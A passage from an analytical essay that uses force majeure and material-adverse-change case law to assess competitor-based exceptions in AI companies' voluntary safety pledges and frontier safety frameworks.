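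Olmos could not control the price of oil, so on a literal reading it had an excuse. The majority rejected this reading because a fall in the market was unlike the listed events and was foreseeable. If the general words covered foreseeable events, they would excuse a party even for a risk that both sides had considered when they wrote the contract. Olmos had agreed to bear all the costs and risks of drilling, and it could have made its promise conditional on finding finance.

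The majority also held that a party need not prove an event was unforeseeable if the clause names it. This agreed with an earlier federal case in which the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas blamed late deliveries on the military build-up for the Vietnam War. The contract named government priorities as an excuse, so it did not matter whether the company had foreseen them. But in 1983 another federal appeals court required a gas supplier to show that its repairs were unforeseeable and infrequent, even though the clause named repairs.

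Luo (2024) describes *TEC Olmos, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Co.* as a standard application of contract principles, but one of the three judges dissented. Justice Brown objected that the majority had required the event to be unforeseeable, a term the parties never wrote into the contract. His reading follows the text more closely, but the majority's protects the other party from an excuse with almost no limits. That protection matters more for a pledge than for a contract, because the public has no chance to negotiate a pledge's wording.

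### Did the event cause the failure?

In the *Point Energy* case, an oil company called MRC had to start a new well by 21 May 2017 to keep part of its lease. It had scheduled the well for 2 June because it had miscalculated the deadline as 19 June. When MRC discovered the mistake, it invoked its force majeure clause, which applied when an event beyond its control delayed its operations. MRC cited the partial collapse of another well, 60 miles away, which had held up the drilling rig for 30 hours in April.

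An appeals court had decided that the clause applied if the event caused a delay, even if it did not cause the missed deadline. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed, because MRC's scheduling error would have made it miss the deadline even without the cave-in. MRC's own drilling superintendent admitted that the rig could have reached the site in time if the company had not chosen to drill two other wells first.

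A party may also struggle to prove causation when the event was undoubtedly severe. After a winter storm caused a power crisis in Texas in February 2021, a state appeals court allowed a suit over $100 million in invoices to continue because the pipeline company Kinder Morgan had not shown that the storm forced it to cut a customer's gas supply (Marfin, 2025, *Kinder Morgan Must Face $100M Texas Storm Billing Dispute*).

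An AI company's internal schedule could likewise show that an outside event did not cause it to break its pledge. Suppose the company has planned a release for March, knows that the promised safeguards will not be ready until June, and then cites a competitor's surprise launch in February as its excuse. The company was already going to break its pledge before the competitor's launch.

### What must the party do in the meantime?

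Many clauses require the party to make reasonable efforts to overcome the event. The UK Supreme Court limited this duty in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024). MUR was shipping bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. After the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company, dollar payments were likely to be late, and MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any resulting loss, but MUR refused.

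The Court of Appeal thought MUR should have accepted, because it would have ended up with the same money. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that reasonable efforts are efforts to perform the contract as written, so a party does not have to accept something else unless the contract clearly requires it. The judges wanted to spare businesses from arguments about whether a substitute is just as good. Similarly, the Second Circuit decided in the painting case that Phillips, the promisor, did not have to offer JN a later auction or a different format.

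This approach makes contracts predictable, but it would leave a large gap in a safety pledge. If a company cannot provide the safeguard it promised, the public will want the next best one. Under the reasoning in these cases, the company owes a fallback only if the pledge includes one, such as a requirement that the company limit a model to a few vetted users until the full safeguards are ready.

A clause may also set a deadline for notice, and a party that misses it can lose the excuse, as Crowell & Moring warn. MRC's lease required a written description of the problem within 60 days. MRC sent its notices after 53 days, but that was more than three weeks after the drilling deadline, and the landowners had already signed new leases with Point Energy. The court decided the case on causation, but the dates show that a notice can meet its deadline and still come too late for the people who need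 it. Notice a month after a dangerous model's release would be of little use, so a pledge would have to require notice before the company departs from its safeguards, or within hours in an emergency.

### How much of the promise does the event excuse?

An event may prevent only part of what a party promised. On 16 March 2020, the governor of Illinois banned dining in restaurants but still allowed takeaway. Hitz, a bankrupt restaurant, relied on a clause that excused its obligations while government orders prevented or hindered them. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Force Majeure Clause Cut an Illinois Debtor’s Rent by 75%*, the judge ordered Hitz to pay 25 percent of its rent for April, May and June because Hitz had estimated that its kitchen and takeaway service took up a quarter of its floor space.

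Hitz owed all of its March rent, which fell due before the order. The landlord argued that a lack of money was no excuse and that Hitz could have applied for government-backed loans. But the judge found that the order itself had prevented the restaurant from operating its dining room, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Hitz Restaurant Group* (2020).

Clauses also differ in how long the excuse lasts. MRC's lease capped it at 180 days, while the contract for the painting let Phillips end the whole agreement. Frustration is more drastic than most clauses because, as Mayer Brown note, a successful claim releases the party from all its remaining obligations. Buyers and sellers of companies have argued in much more detail over the separate question of how severe and lasting a change must be.

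A safety pledge could follow the approach in *Hitz*. Suppose a government asks for early access to a model to defend hospitals against a cyberattack. The emergency would justify giving the model to the defenders while the attack lasts, but not selling it to the public or skipping tests the company could still run.

### Why higher costs are not normally an excuse

Courts have been most consistent in refusing to excuse promises that became more expensive to keep. In *TEC Olmos*, the Texas Court of Appeals relied on its own 1987 decision about Valero, a company that had agreed to buy all the gas from certain land for twenty years. Valero wanted to stop when demand fell at the contract price. The court refused because people sign long contracts at agreed prices to avoid the risk of price changes, and excusing the buyer would shift that risk back to the seller. Bracewell (2026) applies the same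 rule to Iran-related disruption, warning that a company that can still perform at a higher cost will find it hard to claim force majeure.

The Texas storm led to a dispute over how far this rule extends. The storm froze gas wells, and the spot price of gas (the price for immediate delivery) soared. For six days, Pioneer, a gas producer, delivered less than it had promised MIECO. MIECO argued that Pioneer could have bought replacement gas and had merely wanted to avoid the cost. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2024 that Pioneer did not have to prove that delivery was impossible, but sent the case back for a finding on whether Pioneer had tried hard enough.

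Pioneer won in October 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the trial judge found that the storm had made full delivery impracticable. Pioneer had winterised its equipment, reallocated its gas and worked to restore production, and the industry did not expect a producer in its position to buy replacement gas. MIECO had negotiated a duty to buy replacement gas in other contracts but not in this one.

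In *Marathon Oil Co. v. Mercuria Energy America, LLC* (2025), the Business Court of Texas reached a similar result one day earlier. Marathon's contract expressly freed it from seeking other gas supplies, and the judge held that it also did not have to buy replacement gas to meet its delivery obligation. He cited a federal ruling that if sellers had to do so, they could never use a force majeure clause while gas was for sale anywhere in the world, at any price.

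These rulings do not make cost an excuse. The storm physically stopped the wells from producing, and the only question was how much a seller had to spend to work around the stoppage. Olmos had no physical obstacle. The land and the oil were still there, and only the economics had changed.

The legal rule is compatible with the economic case for exceptions, in which a high cost of compliance is the reason for letting a party out, because a party to a contract can usually refuse to perform and pay damages instead. Those damages work like k, the cost of invoking the exception in the worked example. Olmos had agreed in advance to pay $500,000 if it did not perform. Courts can keep force majeure narrow because it excuses a party without payment, while a party that doesn't qualify can still pay damages and leave. A voluntary pledge normally has no damages, so an exception for high costs would let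 the company leave for free unless the pledge attached some other cost to using it.

### Does a race with rivals excuse a safety pledge?

Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that crosses a capability threshold until its safeguards are ready, except in "circumstances beyond its reasonable control". A less careful rival then pulls ahead, and the company releases such a model without the safeguards. Under the tests that courts use, the rival's lead would probably not excuse the release.

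Competition was foreseeable, since OpenAI's 2018 Charter and METR's 2023 wording both addressed it. The company is also partly responsible for it, because each developer's launches and fundraising put pressure on the others, whereas neither Phillips nor JN helped cause the pandemic. The company can still keep its promise, although it may lose customers, staff and investors by doing so.

Promises to withhold a model are unusually hard to excuse because the company can keep them by doing nothing. An earthquake could destroy the laboratory where the company tests its safeguards, but it could not force the company to release the model. Outside events could more plausibly prevent a company from keeping a promise to act, such as a promise to have an outside evaluator test a model by a certain date. A government order to release a model would be a better excuse than a rival's success, because the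 order would force the company to choose between its pledge and the law.

A company could reply that it is free to name competition as a trigger. In *Kodiak*, a 1987 Texas case, the clause covered a partial or entire failure of the gas "supply or market", and the court released a gas buyer after prices collapsed. Troutman Pepper Locke contrasts this result with the many cases in which price changes were no excuse. The majority in *TEC Olmos* accepted that a party that names a risk need not also prove it was unforeseeable. By this reasoning, a pledge that openly allows the company to continue when a careless rival is ahead does not mislead anyone, and holding the company to a stricter promise than it made would be unfair.

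The reply succeeds on foreseeability, but even with the trigger named, the company would still have to show that the rival's conduct, and not its own schedule, caused the departure. A well-drafted clause would also require it to limit the effects and give notice. METR's sample wording includes duties of this kind, but Karnofsky's one-sentence version does not. MIECO could bargain for a duty to buy replacement gas, and did so in other contracts, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot negotiate the pledge, so the wording of competitor exceptions matters even more than it does in a contract.

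The company could also argue frustration of purpose. If it promised to pause to keep a dangerous capability out of the world, and a rival has already released that capability, the pause may achieve nothing, like paying rent on a restaurant that cannot open. This argument is better than one based on cost because it explains why the public might not want the company to keep its promise.

Whether a frustration-of-purpose defense succeeds depends on what the pledge was for. If the purpose was to keep the company's own models from helping anyone build a weapon, a rival's recklessness does not defeat that purpose, and a second dangerous model may still add to the harm. If the purpose was to prevent the harm altogether, the company has a stronger case, but it still has to explain why it made an unconditional promise when it could foresee that others might not join. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses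 of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* advises parties to state a contract's purpose clearly and provide for foreseeable events. An AI company that did both would find it harder to choose a convenient purpose after a rival had moved ahead.

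## How large and lasting must a change be before it releases a party?

A company that agrees to buy another usually waits months to complete the purchase because regulators and shareholders must approve it. Most merger agreements therefore contain a material adverse change (MAC) clause, also called a material adverse effect clause, which lets the buyer leave without paying if the target's business worsens severely in the meantime. Force majeure disputes are mostly about what kind of event occurred and whether it stopped a party from performing. In a MAC dispute, the buyer can often still pay, and the court must decide how bad the change is and how long it will last. AI pledges that depend on a "significant" lead or a "meaningful" increase in risk raise the same two questions.

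### How a MAC clause divides the risk

The clause starts with a general standard. In 2007 the chemical company Hexion agreed to buy Huntsman, another chemical company, unless something happened that was "materially adverse to the financial condition, business, or results of operations" of Huntsman. The agreement set no numerical threshold for "materially".

Carve-outs exclude certain events, however much damage they do. Huntsman's agreement excluded changes in the general economy and anything that affected the chemical industry as a whole, such as a rise in commodity prices. The buyer bore those risks. Under a final proviso, however, an excluded event did count, but "only to the extent" that it hurt Huntsman disproportionately compared with other chemical companies, so the target bore that part of the risk. If an oil shock cut profits by 30 percent across the industry and by 70 percent at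 the target, the buyer could rely only on the extra 40 percentage points, and would still have to show that they amounted to a material adverse change.

Gilson and Schwartz (2005), in *Understanding MACs*, attribute the detailed exceptions that merger agreements have acquired to moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Managers who have secured a price for their company have less reason to look after it, unless the buyer can leave if it deteriorates. But a buyer that could leave after any fall in the market would have less reason to prepare for the merger. Gilson and Schwartz argue that the modern clause addresses both problems by leaving the target with the risks it can do something about and giving the buyer the risks that neither side controls.

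The clause also needs to say who must prove that a qualifying change has occurred. Hexion argued that Huntsman had to prove that no material adverse change had occurred, because the absence of one was a condition of the purchase. The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed. Unless the contract clearly says otherwise, the party that wants to be excused has to prove the change, and it makes little difference whether the term is written as a condition or as a warranty. A similar rule would be valuable for AI pledges, because a company can reword an exception as a condition. The company would gain much less from choosing the less noticeable wording if it had to prove its case either way.

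### Bad results that were not bad for long enough

The leading case is *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001). Tyson, the largest chicken distributor in the United States, won an auction for IBP, the largest beef distributor, at $30 a share. During the auction, Tyson learned that IBP was heading for a slump in the beef business and that one of IBP's subsidiaries had suffered an accounting fraud, but it still raised its bid by $4 a share.

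A severe winter followed, ranchers held back their cattle, and IBP's underlying earnings for the first quarter of 2001 fell 64 percent from a year earlier. IBP also wrote off $60.4 million on the subsidiary. Tyson tried to back out of the merger, citing a material adverse change among other grounds.

The judge, applying New York law, held that a buyer must make a strong showing to invoke a broadly worded clause. He read such a clause as protecting the buyer against unknown events that threaten the target's earning power for a long time, and said a "short-term hiccup in earnings" is not enough. He found that analysts' two-year earnings forecasts for IBP were in line with earlier troughs in the beef cycle, when the company had averaged $1.85 a share. He admitted to being "torn", since IBP could point to only two weeks of healthy results before the agreement's termination date. He decided the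 case on the burden of proof, which fell on Tyson, and ordered it to complete the purchase.

The judge also examined why Tyson wanted to leave. Its founder had decided to abandon the merger because both companies were having a poor year, and the lawyers looked for grounds only afterwards. The judge called this "buyer's regret". As with MRC's missed drilling deadline in Texas, the order of events inside the company undermined its excuse.

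Hexion's case, decided in 2008, was weaker. Huntsman's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) for the first half of that year were almost 20 percent lower than a year earlier, and its forecast for 2008 had dropped by 32 percent. Hexion relied heavily on the missed forecasts, but the court refused to consider them as grounds because the agreement stated that Huntsman did not guarantee any forecast, and Hexion could have bargained for a guarantee. The court instead compared each period with the same period a year before. Huntsman's 2007 earnings were 3 percent below those of 2006, and its 2008 earnings were expected to fall another 7 percent, or 11 percent by Hexion's own estimate. The court held that a lasting change is one that affects earning power over a period measured "in years rather than months".

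Hexion's expert presented evidence that Huntsman was doing much worse than other chemical companies, in the bottom tenth on most measures. The court did not need to decide whether this was right, because the comparison with the industry matters only if the target has first suffered a material adverse change. A company can fall behind its peers without suffering one.

The two sides' estimates in this case show the risk of letting a party calculate for itself whether it has an excuse. Consultants working for Hexion calculated that the merged company would be $858 million short of the money it needed at closing. An expert for Huntsman started from the same model, corrected what he considered its errors, and found a surplus of $124 million. The judge thought litigation had influenced both companies' projections, and that future earnings would probably fall somewhere between them.

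Hexion's own actions had also damaged the deal. It published the consultants' finding of insolvency and sued without first consulting Huntsman, and its chief executive agreed at trial that this had "effectively" killed the bank financing. According to Mondaq's *Hexion v. Huntsman*, the court found some of Hexion's breaches "knowing and intentional", which exposed it to damages above a $325 million cap. The court also ordered Hexion to carry out its duties to help complete the $10.6 billion merger.

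### The first buyer to be released

Ten years later, a buyer won. The German drug company Fresenius had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion. Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018) describes the ruling for Fresenius as probably the first in which a Delaware court let a buyer escape a merger because of a change in the target's business.

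Akorn's results started to collapse almost as soon as it signed. Its operating income in the second quarter of 2017 was 84 percent lower than a year before, the third quarter was worse, and in the fourth Akorn made a loss. EBITDA for the whole year fell by 55 percent. New competitors had entered the market for several of Akorn's most important drugs, and the judge saw no sign that they would leave. Akorn's decline had already lasted a year, whereas IBP's lasted one quarter and had a good explanation.

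Akorn blamed conditions across the generic drug industry, a risk the carve-outs assigned to Fresenius. The judge found that the main causes were specific to Akorn, and that even the industry's troubles had hurt it disproportionately. Akorn also argued that Fresenius had known about these risks when it signed. The court rejected this argument because the agreement did not exclude known risks. Unlike the majority in the Olmos case, the court did not add a requirement that the risks be unforeseeable.

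Fresenius's second ground was Akorn's laboratory data, which investigators found so unreliable that the company could not vouch for its own submissions to regulators. The judge estimated that the problem would cost about $900 million, or 21 percent of Akorn's value under the agreement. He considered this material but did not set a percentage for other cases. *Debevoise Discusses Delaware Chancery Ruling on a Material Adverse Event* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that he found Akorn had breached its assurances and that the breach could be expected to cause a material adverse effect. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision that December.

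### What later buyers could not prove

The exception remained hard to use after *Akorn*. In *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019), Boston Scientific had agreed to buy a start-up with a single medical device, on condition that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. Channel then discovered that its head of quality had falsified records, including some sent to the FDA, while stealing $2.6 million from the company. Boston Scientific terminated the agreement. Channel told the FDA, redid the work and received approval on schedule. The judge accepted that Channel's assurances had been untrue but found no good reason to expect lasting harm, and he ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase. An alarming discovery therefore does not release the other party if the party in trouble has a credible plan to repair the damage.

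*Bardy Diagnostics v. Hill-Rom* (2021) involved a much larger shock. Two weeks after Hill-Rom agreed to buy Bardy, which made a wearable heart monitor, the rate that Medicare paid for the device fell by more than 86 percent. The court still did not release Hill-Rom, which had not proved that the low rate would last for years, since the authorities were still reconsidering it. The agreement also excluded changes in health care law unless they hurt Bardy disproportionately, and Hill-Rom could not show that this one had. The judge found only one company similar enough for a comparison, and the cut had hurt that company too. Compared with medical device makers in general, Bardy would have looked disproportionately harmed. The result of such a test depends heavily on which companies count as peers, so an AI company that chose its own comparison group could often arrange to pass.

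In *AB Stable VIII v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), a South Korean investor had agreed to pay $5.8 billion for fifteen American luxury hotels. The judge decided that the Covid-19 pandemic was a "calamity", which the material adverse change (MAC) clause excluded, so the collapse in bookings did not release the buyer. But the seller had also promised to run the hotels in the ordinary course of business, consistent with past practice. It had closed two of them and cut staff and services at the rest without asking for the buyer's consent. This breach released the buyer, even though the seller's response was reasonable in a pandemic. This promise was easier to apply than the MAC clause because the judge could compare what the seller did with what it used to do, without predicting how long hotels would stay empty.

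In *Snow Phipps v. KCake* (2021), a private equity firm had agreed to buy DecoPac, a supplier of cake decorations to supermarkets, for $550 million. Sales dropped sharply for some weeks in the spring of 2020 and then began to recover, so the judge found no material adverse change. The buyer also argued that it was excused since it lacked the loans on which the purchase depended. The judge rejected this because the buyer had not made reasonable efforts to get them. Under the prevention doctrine, a party cannot rely on the failure of a condition if its own breach contributed materially to that failure. She ordered the buyer to complete the purchase.

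The prevention doctrine applies readily to AI pledges. Suppose a company promises to withhold a model until its safeguards are ready, unless the safeguards prove "infeasible", and then moves half of its safety engineers to product work. If the safeguards then prove infeasible with the remaining staff, the company has helped create the condition that would release it, and a court that followed *Snow Phipps* would not accept the excuse.

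### What the clause does outside court

Buyers seldom win these cases, but the clause affects many more deals than reach a judge. Denis and Macias (2013) found in *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics* that material adverse events were the underlying cause of 69 percent of acquisition terminations and 80 percent of renegotiations, and that the renegotiations changed the price substantially. The researchers, not judges, classified the causes, and some buyers would have pressed for a lower price even without a clause. Acquisitions with fewer carve-outs, which leave the buyer more ways out, also tended to have higher premiums at signing. In Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals*, Denis likewise expected stronger rights to walk away to bring higher premiums, but also more terminations and renegotiations.

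In November 2019 the luxury group LVMH agreed to buy the jeweller Tiffany for $135 a share, or about $16 billion. In September 2020 it announced that it could not complete the purchase, citing a request from the French government for a delay, and it later argued that the pandemic had caused a material adverse effect. Tiffany sued in Delaware. Before the trial, the companies agreed on $131.50 a share, a cut of 2.6 percent that saved LVMH roughly $425 million, so no judge decided whether LVMH had a valid excuse. LVMH got the discount because Tiffany's shareholders preferred a slightly lower price to the risk of losing in court.

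*Akorn* probably increased this leverage. In *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, Slack and Glasser (2018) noted that many lawyers had come to believe that courts would never find a material adverse effect, and expected the ruling to help buyers renegotiate. It is less clear whether this bargaining improves deals. In *Mergers, MACs, and COVID-19*, Quinn (2021) says the idea that these clauses lead to efficient renegotiation after a shock is overstated.

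An exception in an AI pledge could likewise have effects without anyone invoking it. A company with a vague right to leave might persuade an outside evaluator to accept a shorter test, or a government to accept a weaker safeguard, in return for keeping the rest of the pledge. Unlike Tiffany's shareholders, who could refuse the lower price and risk losing in court, the public has no such choice.

### Why lawyers keep the words vague

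Lawyers still write "material" after many disputes over the word, although they could use a number instead and let the buyer leave if, for example, annual earnings fall by more than 40 percent. The usual explanation is cost. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis 2005) treats drafting and litigation as two stages of one investment. A vague term saves money on drafting but may cost more in litigation, which can be worthwhile if a dispute is unlikely. The parties can make litigation more efficient by agreeing in advance who bears the burden of proof and how strong the proof must be.

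Choi and Triantis (2010) argue in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* that this explanation is incomplete, because a threshold for earnings or share price is easy to draft and check. But such a threshold produces wrong results. A rule that freed the buyer after a 50 percent fall in quarterly earnings would have released Tyson because of one cold winter. It would also bind a buyer whose target had reported good earnings while its laboratory records were worthless.

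Choi and Triantis also argue that the expense of litigation can be useful, because it discourages a seller with a bad case from suing. Suppose the seller will lose 100 if the buyer leaves, and a court will side with the seller 80 percent of the time if the business is sound and 20 percent of the time if it has collapsed. Before legal costs, suing gains the seller an average of 80 if the business is sound and 20 if it has collapsed. If a lawsuit costs 30, only the seller of a sound business will sue. The buyer can then expect a lawsuit only when it leaves without a good excuse, so it has less reason to invent one. If a lawsuit costs 10, both sellers sue, and if it costs 90, neither does. Vague wording therefore works best when a lawsuit costs between 20 and 80, and the parties can adjust the stakes by agreeing on a fee for leaving. Choi and Triantis do not claim that a vague clause beats every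 other solution to these problems.

This defence of vagueness does not carry over to a voluntary pledge, because it depends on an opponent who loses a great deal if the company leaves, knows the facts and can afford to contest a false excuse. When an AI company reads "meaningfully" in its own favour, the harm is spread over the public, and no single person loses enough to justify the cost of a challenge. Most critics also lack access to the company's test results. Without the threat of a challenge, a vague word still creates uncertainty but no longer screens out false excuses. A numerical threshold may then be the better choice, even though it will sometimes release the company too early or hold it too long.

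### "Meaningfully" and "significant lead"

OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that depend on competitors and use words that, like "material", don't fix an amount by themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided the adjustment does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm. In Anthropic's 2026 policy, part of the promise to delay depends on whether the company has a "significant lead" over its competitors.

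Reading "meaningful" and "significant" as strictly as Delaware courts read merger exceptions could weaken these two policies. In a merger agreement the demanding word is in the exception, so a high standard keeps the promise in force. In these policies the demanding word is in the limit on the company's freedom, so a high standard loosens that limit. If an increase in risk had to be as large and lasting as Akorn's collapse to count as "meaningful", OpenAI could greatly weaken its safeguards before the limit applied. If a "significant" lead had to last for years, Anthropic would hardly ever have one, and the duty that depends on it would hardly ever apply. The public would benefit more from Delaware's rule on the burden of proof, which would require OpenAI to show that the added risk was not meaningful and Anthropic to show that its lead was not significant.

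The strict reading helps with a clause that releases a company when a rival pulls ahead. If the clause requires a "material" lead and the rival's best model is three months ahead, that lead would almost certainly be too short under the test in *IBP* and *Hexion*. The lead also passes regularly between developers, which would count against the company too. In *Hexion*, Huntsman's earnings usually fell in the second half of the year, so the court gave little weight to another such fall after the agreement. If a rival takes the lead with each launch and loses it with the next, the company should compare the current gap with the gap at the same stage of earlier launches.

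The company could fairly argue that the test should count model generations instead of years. The Delaware judges chose a long period because they assumed that a corporate buyer was investing for the long term, and they tied the period to what was commercially reasonable. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so a three-month lead might last a whole generation. Even under that test, a lead that disappears with the next release would not qualify.

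A better argument is that a short lead could have permanent consequences. Courts ask whether the damage to earnings will last, and a brief event can do lasting damage. The first developer to automate AI research might stay ahead permanently, even if it got there only three months before its rivals. A company making this argument would need evidence that a rival was about to automate AI research and that the rival's lead would last. Tyson and Hexion also forecast lasting harm, and both lost because they could not support their forecasts.

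Even that inquiry depended on powers that nobody has over a voluntary pledge. Tyson's change of mind and the circumstances of Hexion's insolvency report became known because the other side sued, obtained documents and questioned executives under oath. An AI company that cites a rival's lead can withhold its forecasts, release schedule and reasons unless the pledge obliges it to show them to someone.

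## What happens when the exception depends on what competitors do?

To use an exception that depends on competitors, a company has to judge their models and safeguards as well as its own. Such terms are common. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

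Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, consider this practice unusual. Other industries also assess marginal risk. A principle of European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which stops operators from falling behind. An AI company, however, can use a comparison with a careless rival to lower its own standards. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept that.

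### What each company's clause allows

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed exception. OpenAI defines two levels of dangerous capability. High capability significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and Critical capability creates new kinds of risk of severe harm. The exception applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area, such as biological weapons, if it meets four conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

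A rival can also influence OpenAI in ways these conditions do not cover. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but at this step it has no specific duty to stay more protective than the rival. A careless rival could therefore lower the standard without OpenAI invoking the exception.

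OpenAI had expected to update the 2025 version of its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. However, its post *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated the Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 version. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would develop the framework further. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, has no competitor exception. Under that document, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

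Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) starts from the idea that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them. When Google decides whether a misuse risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less protected. It may also accept weaker security against theft than it recommends if similar models have the same level of security. The framework does not require Google to announce these comparisons or to do better than its competitors.

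OpenAI and Google define dangerous models without reference to rivals. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Google sets its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. But under Meta's February 2025 framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because the catastrophe could happen with either one alone.

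In the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), conditions about competitors mostly add to the company's duties, although earlier versions let it lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. An appendix describes three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if its help with research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress.

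In the first scenario, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic must match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary. In the third, a competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

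Suppose that two rivals are close behind Anthropic, one careful and one careless. Neither duty to delay applies, because Anthropic has close competitors and not all of them are safe. The careless rival's presence frees Anthropic from having to pause, as it would under an exception, but Anthropic doesn't have to invoke one.

The policy places some conditions on this freedom. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it did to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

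| Company and version | What a careless rival changes | Disclosure | If rivals' safeguards are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may weaken safeguards in the same area | Public acknowledgement | The exception is unavailable |
| Google, April 2026 | Google may accept weaker protection against misuse and theft | None attached to the comparison | No stated rule |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model may stay below the critical threshold | None in the quoted test | No stated rule |
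| Anthropic, July 2026 | The duties to delay may not apply | Extra analysis if Anthropic relies on marginal risk | The duty to match careful rivals does not apply |

The last column may matter most in practice, because companies seldom know much about each other's safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it can relax its own safeguards, so it must keep them in place when it doesn't know. Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, and is free not to match them otherwise. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

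### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic defends making promises depend on what rivals do by arguing that if one developer paused alone, careless developers could take the lead. Karnofsky made much the same argument in 2024. Anthropic adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In July 2026, Anthropic accepted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

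Security is the clearest example of Google's version of this exception. If three companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief will try to steal from the one with the weakest defences. If another company spends heavily on protecting its own model, that may do little to stop the thief from getting the capability.

The claim about pausing needs more support, because a developer that pauses at least removes its own risk. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has an independent 5 percent chance. The total risk is about 6 percent if both continue and 5 percent if the careful one pauses. Continuing would therefore make the world safer only if the careful developer's presence lowered the careless one's risk to below about 4 percent. It might do that by sharing safety methods or winning support for regulation. Anthropic names such mechanisms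 but does not estimate the size of their effect.

Even if a pause would do harm, that supports continuing to develop leading models more than it supports weakening safeguards. A company can keep building those models while it blocks requests for help with weapons. But safeguards are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitored. A company that drops such a safeguard because a rival has none saves money, and it cannot defend that decision by citing the harm a pause would do.

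The same post describes a partial pause that OpenAI began without waiting for its rivals. It stopped one stage of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. This short pause doesn't show what would happen if a leading company stopped for a year. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but the proposals their leaders made that September relied on cooperation and some regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for collective action among developers, with governments helping them monitor and coordinate.

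### Three judgments about a rival

Williams and colleagues argue that a company has to make three difficult assessments to use an exception like OpenAI's properly. It first has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, which companies struggle to do even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards, it was still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results, which may be based on different methods or exaggerate what the model can do. Joint testing would help, and companies have sometimes collaborated on it.

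The company then has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals may keep their safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and an outsider who only uses the model cannot see all of them. Two developers may also reach the same level of protection by different methods. It is also hard to decide whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" to OpenAI's own standard. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the safeguards standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

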